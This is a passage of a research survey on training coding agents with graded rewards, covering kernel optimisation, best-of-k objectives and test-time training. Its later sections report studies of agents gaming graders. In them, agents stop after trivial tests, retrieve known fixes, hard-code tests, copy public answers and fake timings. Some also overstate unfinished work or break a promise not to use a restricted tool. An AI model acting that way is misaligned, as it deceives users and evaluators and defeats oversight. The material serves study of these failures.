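The model made 16 runs per task and received the evaluator's results after each turn. Each of the 64 turns became a separate training example, and GRPO compared all 64 with each other. The model carried forward a summary of its earlier reasoning instead of the full text, to keep the record short.

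Baronio and colleagues tried sums and maxima of later scores, with discounts of 0.4 and 0.8. The sum with a discount of 0.4 worked best when the trained model had eight turns, although it did worse on the first turn. With fewer turns, the maximum with a discount of 0.8 did better.

They also trained the same base model on single turns and tested the models on 100 new tasks. Each model could write 128 kernels per task, divided into many short runs or fewer long ones. The table gives the average speedup over PyTorch of the fastest correct kernel, counting tasks with no correct kernel as 0.

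| Runs per task | Untrained | Single-turn training | Multi-turn training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 runs of one turn | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 32 runs of four turns | 0.47 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| 16 runs of eight turns | 0.53 | 0.85 | 1.10 |

Multi-turn training made the model slightly worse at one-shot answers and much better at using feedback. Going from one turn to eight improved its result by 69% and the single-turn model's by 21%. Both models solved 82% of the tasks in the longest runs, so the difference between them was in speed.

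This is fairly direct evidence that training can teach a model to improve its work across turns. But the evidence comes from one model of each kind, and multi-turn training used 64 kernels per task at each step, compared with 16 for single-turn training. The extra data may account for some of the gain, although the single-turn reward had already levelled off. Both models trained on the same graded score, so the experiment compares numbers of turns, not kinds of reward.

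Kevin beat OpenAI's o4-mini, which reached 0.78 in the same test. That was a notable result in 2025, but both models are now old.

### Correct but barely faster

*Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), one of Kevin's successors, shows that a graded reward can still produce something like satisficing. The team trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters over up to three turns. A correct kernel earned 1 plus its speedup over PyTorch, with the speedup capped at 3. Each turn's credit was the undiscounted sum of its own reward and those of later turns.

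The training method compared each attempt with the average of the other attempts at the same turn. If four attempts earn 0, 0, 0 and 4, the average of all four is 1, which would give the successful attempt an advantage of 3. Excluding that attempt from the average raises its advantage to 4, so rare successes get more weight.

When Liu and colleagues rewarded each turn with only its own score, first-turn kernels became much worse. With the full sum of scores, multi-turn training improved both the first turn and later ones, whereas it had made Kevin's first turn slightly worse. The two studies differ in their models, programming languages, discounts and comparison groups, so the cause of this difference is unclear.

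During training, the share of kernels at least as fast as PyTorch kept rising, but the share at least 1.2 times as fast stopped rising after about 100 steps. The model had learned to replace a trivial operation and leave the rest to PyTorch, a behaviour the researchers call lazy optimisation. In one case, the model's own kernel accounted for 0.014% of the total running time.

The reward formula may explain this. A correct kernel at PyTorch's speed scores 2 points more than an incorrect one, but making it 20% faster adds only 0.2. The researchers therefore added a term for the share of running time spent in the model's own kernels. In a better solution to the same task, that share was 86%, which would add 0.86 points. They also discarded training examples with a share below 30%. Together, these changes substantially raised the number of kernels that reached 1.2 times PyTorch's speed.

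An older model, AutoTriton, was trained only for correctness. On one level of the KernelBench tasks, 30.6% of its kernels matched PyTorch's speed and 9.2% reached 1.2 times that speed. The figures for the 8-billion-parameter Dr. Kernel model were 46.0% and 20.0%. AutoTriton also did not improve its kernels when given feedback over several turns. This would be expected of a model rewarded only for correctness, but the two models differ in more than their rewards.

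When the 14-billion-parameter model had more turns than it had trained on, its last kernel reached 1.2 times PyTorch's speed in 31.6% of cases, and its best kernel from any turn did so in 47.8%. The model often replaced a good kernel with a worse one, so a harness that returns only the last version would lose about a third of the successes.

Most of the speedups also depended on a weak baseline. When Liu and colleagues used the output of PyTorch's compiler as the baseline instead, the share of kernels that reached 1.2 times the baseline's speed fell from 25.6% to 1.9% for the 14-billion-parameter model with its usual three turns, and from 28.6% to 3.6% for GPT-5.

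In *MusaCoder*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tie the reward for a run to its first turn, so that practice at revision doesn't make first answers worse. When every attempt at a hard task fails, they turn the failures into repair tasks with the error messages attached, so the model can learn from a group of attempts that would otherwise have taught it nothing. They report that their 27-billion-parameter model beats Claude Opus 4.7 on KernelBench. *CUDA Agent* (2026) comes closer to an ordinary coding agent, with a limit of 150 turns per run in training and 200 in evaluation.

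### When only the best attempt counts

Kevin and Dr. Kernel both train a model to raise its average reward. That makes sense if the model will get a few tries at each of many tasks, but not if someone will run it many times on one problem and keep only the best result.

Suppose one model always scores 0.6, while another scores 0.95 one time in ten and 0.1 otherwise, for an average of 0.185. If each makes 20 attempts, the chance that the second model scores 0.95 at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Its expected best score is therefore 0.1 + 0.85 × 0.88, or about 0.85. The erratic model has the higher expected best score whenever each model makes at least nine attempts, but training on the average score would favour the steady one.

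A developer can train for the best attempt directly. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) does so for code with an objective called max@k, the expected highest reward among k attempts:

max@k = E[max(R₁, …, R_k)]

For pass/fail rewards, this becomes pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. If each attempt passes independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A small increase in p raises pass@k by about k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that increase. With eight attempts, this multiplier is about 5.6 for a problem the model solves 5% of the time and almost zero for one it solves 90% of the time. Training for pass@k therefore concentrates on problems the model rarely solves.

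Training on pass@k reduces success on single attempts. *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 70B on programming contest problems. Training on average reward gave the highest success rate for one attempt, and training on pass@k gave the highest for eight. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that learning the objective is also, in general, k times as demanding as ordinary reinforcement learning.

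Within a single run, the value of another attempt depends on the best score so far, as in the stopping rules discussed earlier. *MaxCode* (2026) therefore includes the best reward so far when it estimates the value of the next step.

Favoring only the best solutions can also narrow what a model tries. Before reinforcement learning, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned their model on its own correct kernels. When they kept only the best kernel for each task, the randomness of the model's output fell to about a tenth of what it had been. They switched to keeping four to eight different correct kernels, because a model that always writes the same kind of program explores little.

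### Training on one problem

Training for the best attempt makes most sense when there is only one problem to solve. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) presents TTT-Discover, a method that keeps training a model while it works on such a problem. By contrast, AlphaEvolve and similar systems leave the model's weights unchanged.

The model, gpt-oss-120b, makes 512 attempts per step for 50 steps. After each step, the program updates a small set of added weights and stores the new solutions. Later attempts start from stored solutions, so a program can improve over many steps although each attempt is a single answer. The training method chooses the stored solution s with the highest value of

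Q(s) + c × P(s) × √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s))

Q is the best reward that any attempt starting from s has achieved, or the reward of s itself if the model hasn't started from it yet. P is higher for solutions that rank higher, n counts the attempts that started from s or its descendants, T is the total number of attempts, and c sets how much weight rarely tried solutions get. Because Q is the best reward instead of the average, the model can still return to a solution that once led to an excellent program, even if most attempts from it achieve little.

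The training objective is log E[e^(βR)], where R is the reward and β controls how much extra weight high rewards get. Dividing this by β puts it on the same scale as the rewards. The steady model from the example then scores 0.6 at any β. The erratic one scores 0.28 at β = 2 and 0.72 at β = 10, so it outscores the steady model when β is large enough.

If three attempts score 0.1, 0.6 and 0.95, training on the average gives them advantages of −0.45, 0.05 and 0.40. At β = 10, the new objective gives them −1.00, −0.91 and 1.91, so the attempt that scored 0.6 is strongly discouraged instead of slightly encouraged. These figures omit a term that keeps the model near its original weights. The method adjusts β for each starting solution because training becomes unstable if β is too large and stops distinguishing late improvements if it is too small.

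Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the parts separately on a GPU kernel from a public competition, with the same number of attempts in each run. The best human entry ran in 1,371 microseconds.

| Training objective | Start of each attempt | Best kernel (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | from scratch | 5,352 |
| Average reward | from scratch | 5,329 |
| Best attempts, β adjusted | from scratch | 5,274 |
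| No training | stored solution | 2,061 |
| Average reward | stored solution | 1,986 |
| Best attempts, β fixed | stored solution | 1,484 |
| Best attempts, β adjusted | stored solution | 1,203 |

Reusing solutions made the largest difference. Adding training on the average brought almost no further improvement, while adding training for the best attempts cut the time by a further 42%. These results come from single runs on one problem, and the researchers acknowledge that more tuning might have helped the weaker versions.

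A full TTT-Discover training run costs about 500 dollars. The method beat the best human kernel in this competition on four types of graphics processor, but it did not beat the top human entry in a second kernel competition. Its programs would have won two past AtCoder contests. On the Erdős problem described earlier, where lower is better, it reached 0.380876, beating AlphaEvolve's 0.380924. The best of 25,600 answers drawn from the untrained model scored 0.380906, which also beat AlphaEvolve. The Claude Code run described earlier did slightly better than TTT-Discover without any weight updates, though it used a stronger model and had access to published results.

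*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su et al., 2025) combined the same two ingredients with a more standard objective. The system stores up to 10,000 programs. At each step, it picks 32 of them, asks the model for 16 edits of each, and updates the model's weights with GRPO. An edit gets a negative reward if it leaves the program unchanged or reproduces any stored program. Otherwise, the model could earn a high reward by resubmitting its best program, a weakness that discounted sums share.

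GRPO maximizes the average reward, but on some tasks Wang and colleagues reshaped the reward to favour scores near the record. They rescaled scores to between 0 and 1 and sometimes cubed them. After cubing, an improvement from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.217 to the reward, while one from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.007.

When packing 26 circles, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 2.35 over three training runs of 200 steps. The same search without training averaged 2.10 after 600 steps. With or without training, an 8-billion-parameter model slightly beat AlphaEvolve's published result. Training gave a better average than a longer search without training in six of seven combinations of model and problem. Each run of the 8-billion-parameter model produced about 33,000 programs, compared with 25,600 for TTT-Discover, which used a much larger model.

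Some of what the model learned about revising programs carried over to other problems. Wang and colleagues trained the small model for 150 steps on circle packing, then used it without further training to search for solutions to problems it hadn't trained on. It improved programs faster than the original model did. By contrast, training that always restarted from the initial program did worse than searching without training.

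*Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) reduces the amount of training by updating only a small model that proposes high-level changes, not the larger model that writes the solutions.

These methods need graded rewards. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say their method doesn't yet work with pass/fail rewards. On a hard pass/fail problem, every attempt earns 0 until one passes, which ends the search.

### What training does to stopping

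Kevin's runs had a fixed number of turns, and TTT-Discover and ThetaEvolve ran for a set number of steps, so their models never had to decide when to stop. None of the coding studies described here compares pass/fail with graded rewards over many turns on the same model and tasks, or tests how changing the reward affects when an agent stops. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of systems in which one model directs others, also found no entry in its collection that directly trains the decision to stop.

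*Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changed the reward for stopping in an image-editing task and measured the result. The model repeatedly revises an image to match a description and can declare itself done after any round. In one version, it lost 0.5 points for declaring a wrong image done and earned nothing extra for declaring a correct one done. Stopping was then worthwhile only when the model was certain, and accuracy kept rising over three rounds.

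The other version added a bonus for correctly declaring an image done and a penalty for editing one that was already correct. Stopping therefore earned more expected reward than editing once the model was more than 50% confident that the image was correct. With the same starting model and amount of training, this version reached a final accuracy of 79%, compared with 82% for the first. Of the 116 images that were still wrong at the end, the model had declared 112 done.

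So a reward can teach a model to stop too early, even when the bonus goes only to correct stops. That result comes from a single pair of runs on image tasks with answers marked right or wrong, and it may not carry over to coding agents, which can gather evidence by running tests. But a developer who penalises needless turns to shorten a coding agent's runs would also be changing the balance between stopping and continuing.

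## Agents that work to the grader

A model that trains on thousands of graded tasks may learn how graders tend to work, as well as how to do the tasks. Fu describes behavior like this in *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*. While training and evaluating large coding agents, Fu saw them reason about which tests the evaluation would probably run, write a few easy tests of their own, and stop as soon as these passed, without covering unusual cases or meeting the real requirement. Fu uses an illustration from DeepMind research, in which an agent tests its function only on an empty list and then writes a function that always returns an empty list.

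Fu says that the problem tends to get worse in larger models, and that a crude loop forcing the agent to continue helps a lot. But this is a case report without measurements, so it can't show how common the behaviour is. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports a related problem, severe overselling, such as declaring an unfinished task done, in 1.8% of sessions in SWE-chat, a public collection of real transcripts. That rate doesn't include agents that do too little but describe their work honestly.

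### Doing too little, copying and cheating

Fu's agents did just enough to pass a check they had imagined, and they didn't tamper with anything. This behaviour is easy to confuse with two others. Suppose an agent has to repair a date-reading function that can't handle 29 February.

| Behaviour | What the agent does | Would better hidden tests catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Doing just enough for an imagined check | tests two ordinary dates and submits when they pass | yes, if they include a leap year |
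| Finding a known solution | copies the repair from a later version of the project | no, because the repair is correct |
| Exploiting a flaw in the evaluator | makes the test program report a pass whatever the code does | only if the agent can't interfere with those tests too |

An agent can also do too little without guessing anything about the grader. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5 describes agentic "laziness", in which models stop too soon, give incomplete answers or cut corners. Anthropic discusses it alongside the limit of the context window, which long training runs increasingly reach. It trained Haiku 4.5 with precise information about how much of the context window the model had used, and the model learned to wrap up near the limit and keep working when it had room left. Anthropic reports that this helped, along with other measures, but gives no rates.

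An agent may submit an unfinished patch because it misjudges how much space it has left or because it expects a shallow check, and the two causes call for different training. In the AgentGA contest runs, agents typically stopped with about 40% of the space unused, which either cause could explain.

### Testing whether a model follows its grader

To find out whether a model's beliefs about its grader drive its behaviour, researchers have to change those beliefs and observe how the behaviour changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They define reward seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

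*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) explains that reward seeking differs from reward hacking and that neither implies the other. A model may skip difficult tests out of habit, without thinking about a grader. Another may think about the grader constantly and still do honest work because it expects the grader to reward that.

Telling a model in the prompt what the grader rewards is an unreliable test, because a capable model may not believe it or may realise it is being tested. The researchers instead fine-tuned models on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python), while OpenAI's leadership wants ordinary loops. They trained a second copy of the model on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents never described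 how AI models behave, because a model could have imitated the behaviour described.

The measure is the difference between the two copies:

gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them − rate when leadership wants them

If one copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the other in 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. The opposing preference is needed because a model that learned only the grader's preference might treat it as the users' preference too. As a check, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps pointed to the right authority each time.

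They then tested several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that targeted only capabilities, not safety. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on, while gaps between other authorities changed little. In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. Late in training, it broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. Early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%.

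Training the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit tests had a similar effect. It raised the average gap on the choice between comprehensions and loops from 33 points to 86. Kimi K2.5 changed far less after similar training.

These results support part of Fu's explanation, because they show that a model can come to act on its beliefs about a grader. None of the tests measured whether such beliefs make agents stop early. The o3 results also come from one training run, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. *Why do models task game* comes closer to Fu's case, because it examines actions that only appear to complete a task, including false claims that the work is finished. DeepSeek v4 Pro's beliefs about oversight and about how capable the grader was affected whether it took such actions.

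### Looking up the fix

Bug-repair benchmarks use bugs that programmers have already fixed, so the answer is often available online. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports an audit by Cursor, which sells a coding tool and trains its own model, Composer. An auditing agent read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro without knowing which had passed. It judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix instead of deriving it. Opus found the fix on the web in 57% of all runs and in the project's stored history in 9%.

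Cursor then removed the history and blocked internet access except to approved package sources. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Composer 2.5 from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a percentage point.

If Opus 4.8 had been unable to solve any of the tasks where it retrieved a fix, its score would have fallen to about 32% (37% of 87.1), much further than it did. So it apparently could have solved most of them without looking up the fix, although it may have remembered some fixes from training. Blocking the internet also removes ordinary documentation, which may account for part of the drop.

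Retrieval may also increase with effort. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 scored about 4 to 5 points lower in the stricter set-up at its three lowest effort settings and 8 to 9 points lower at the two highest. Jain adds in a footnote that the model attempted retrieval more often when the prompt told it to keep working without stopping. That instruction is a common remedy for agents that stop early, but once an agent has a plausible patch for a bug, it may have little left to do except look for the official one.

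Cursor has a commercial interest in these results, because Jain recommends benchmarks built on private code, such as Cursor's own. But Jain reports that Cursor's model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro.

Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* had the same problem. In one part of this benchmark, agents write missing tests for existing programs. In July 2026, Scale Labs changed the tasks because newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, had started looking up the original solutions online, in the project history and in installed packages. In the same update, Scale Labs announced that it was doubling the step limit for newer models from 250 to 500. Comparing scores from before and after would therefore mix the effects of both changes.

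SWE Atlas also has safeguards against easy tests like the one Fu saw. An agent's tests must pass on the working program and fail once the evaluator removes the code they should test. This catches tests that check nothing, but the empty-list test would meet both conditions, because it also fails when the function is missing. A language model therefore compares the tests with a rubric, a list of cases that experts require. For a program that exports documents, one required case is that changing a file's timestamp triggers a new copy. An agent might try to guess this rubric too, but it would have to write tests for the required cases to satisfy it.

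In ordinary work, looking up an existing fix is often sensible, and the user mainly needs to know where it came from. Anthropic tests whether agents tell the user this by giving them programming tasks whose answer they can find, for example in a newer version of the software. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less likely than Sonnet 5, and slightly less likely than Opus 5.5, to use such an answer without telling the user.

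### When exploiting a flaw pays

Suppose an evaluator times programs, and a flaw lets a program report a false running time. If the pass mark is 5 seconds and an agent's program takes 4, the agent gains nothing by reporting a false time. If the program takes 6 seconds and the agent can't improve it, a false time is the only way to pass. When the score is the speedup itself, the agent can always score higher with a false time than with any honest result.

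The same incentives affect training. Suppose the reward is the reported speedup, and seven of eight attempts honestly double a program's speed while one falsely reports a speedup of 100. The average reward is 14.25, so the false result gets an advantage of 85.75 and each honest attempt gets −12.25. Training would strongly reinforce the exploit and discourage the honest attempts.

If the pass mark is a speedup of 1.5, all eight attempts pass and none gets an advantage. If it is 3, only the false result passes, and it gets an advantage of 0.875 while the others get −0.125. A pass mark therefore removes the incentive to cheat only when the model can meet it honestly. Capping the speedup score at 3 also reduces the exploit's advantage to 0.875, so an upper limit on a graded reward greatly reduces the damage from a single exploit.

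Anthropic's tests of its 2025 Claude models show how a pass mark can encourage cheating when a task is impossible. On a set of impossible coding tasks, Haiku 4.5 cheated 30% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 53% and Opus 4.1 80%. When the models were instructed not to hard-code the tests and to report infeasible tasks, the rates fell to 23%, 20% and 45%. On difficult but possible problems that had led earlier models to cheat, the rates for the same three models were 6%, 1% and 14%. The two sets of tasks differ in other ways too, so impossibility may not explain the whole gap.

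For graded tasks, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) comes closest to a direct comparison. OpenAI's o3 exploited the evaluator or task set-up in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a collection of tasks in which many scores are pass/fail and none can exceed 1. Exploitation was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, which has graded tasks in AI research. One program METR describes was supposed to be a fast GPU kernel, but instead of doing the calculation, it found and returned the correct answer that the evaluator had already computed. It also interfered with the timing, so it appeared to finish almost instantly.

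The type of score may not be the reason for this difference. METR notes that o3 could read the entire scoring program on RE-Bench, that those tasks may have been harder, and that the harnesses differed. METR also looked for exploits differently on the two benchmarks. Its staff read every RE-Bench run in the task families where high scores had revealed cheating, but only the HCAST runs that another model had flagged. A fair test would give the same agent the same task and evaluator, once with a pass mark and once with an open-ended score, but none of these studies did that.

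However, open-ended scores can make cheating easier to detect. An implausibly high score on RE-Bench gave METR a reason to inspect a run, whereas a false pass on HCAST has the same score as an honest one. Neither searching for high scores nor using a monitoring model caught every exploit. In one set of RE-Bench runs by an older Claude model, the two methods together found five exploits, of which the search found three and the monitor found four.

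### The cost of asking for more

Asking an agent for a better score can get it to resume work after it stops early, but it can also lead it to cheat. *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 34 machine-learning tasks. Each agent had training data, a program to improve, and a public test set that included the answers. For up to 30 rounds, the user reported the agent's public score and asked for a better one. A private test set showed whether the improvement was real.

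In 403 of 1,326 runs, the agent exploited the public answers, mostly by copying them into its predictions or training on them. In a smaller pilot, public accuracy reached 100% in all ten runs, while private accuracy stayed near 81%. Stronger pressure from the user moved the average first exploit from round 19.67 to round 4.08. Models that did better on the private tests also tended to exploit the public answers more.

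Many runs by GPT models ended early because the agent cheated by copying the answers, got a perfect public score, and had nothing left to gain.

Explicitly telling the agent not to exploit the public answers reduced the share of exploitative runs from 100% to 8.3% in one comparison. But METR found that on one RE-Bench task, instructions not to cheat made almost no difference to o3. It still planned to exploit the evaluator in most runs, including 14 of 20 when the prompt described the work as helping scientists, with real-world consequences. The models and tasks differ, but METR's result shows that a prompt alone isn't a dependable safeguard.

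Private tests are a better safeguard against copied answers, which don't help with new data. Running the evaluator out of the agent's reach, as FrontierCS 2 does, would also have prevented the kernel exploit. But Højmark and colleagues cite a METR evaluation in which GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

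Monitoring an agent's runs can reveal when it exploits the grader, but METR warns against simply penalising detected exploits in training. If a monitor catches nine in ten obvious exploits but only one in ten subtle ones, penalising those it catches discourages the obvious exploits while most subtle ones still earn a reward. METR suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the grader and then fixing them.

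### Code that becomes harder to extend

Even a flawless evaluator measures only what its designers included. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), early-2025 agents worked on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. They often wrote code that worked but wasn't usable without changes, because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality.

Some weaknesses in code become a problem only when the program has to change, so *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents repeatedly extend their own code. In one of its 36 problems, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files. It then adds two more programming languages, search by code structure, automatic corrections, and finally three more languages. An agent that writes its first version only for Python may have to rewrite much of it later. Each stage begins with a fresh conversation and the code from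 the previous stage, and the agent never sees the tests.

Besides correctness, the researchers measured structural erosion, which is the share of a program's complexity that lies in its most complicated functions. They calculate the weight of each function as

weight = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function, so every additional "if" raises it. A function's weight is its complexity times the square root of its number of lines, and erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a function with complexity 15 and 100 lines has a weight of 15 × 10 = 150. Five functions with complexity 3 and 25 lines each have a combined weight of 5 × 3 × 5 = 75. The erosion of a program made up of these six functions is 150/225, or 0.67.

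Erosion increased during 77% of the agents' runs and in 53% of 473 human-maintained Python projects. Average erosion was 0.68 in the agents' programs and 0.34 in the human projects. The share of redundant or duplicated lines was 44% for agents and 19% for the human projects. The comparison is rough, because each stage of an agent's run adds a whole feature, while a human programmer's recorded change may affect only a few lines.

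No agent passed every stage of any problem. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of the 196 stages. This measure includes the tests from earlier stages, so one old mistake can cause repeated failures. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of stages when only the tests for the new feature were counted. The average pass rate on the main required features fell from 64.6% at the first stage of a problem to 35.5% at the last. Erosion may have contributed to this decline, but later stages may also have been harder, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

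A prompt that asked for cleaner code by listing bad habits to avoid reduced GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but its strict pass rate fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. Agents given such prompts usually started with cleaner code, but it still got worse from stage to stage.

Neither a pass mark nor a speed score discourages erosion. A developer could penalize erosion in the reward, but that would give the agent another number to exploit. In the example above, splitting the complicated function into two with a complexity of 8 each would reduce erosion from 0.67 to zero, even if the code became no easier to extend. Hidden tests of later changes are harder to exploit this way, because the agent has to make the changes work.
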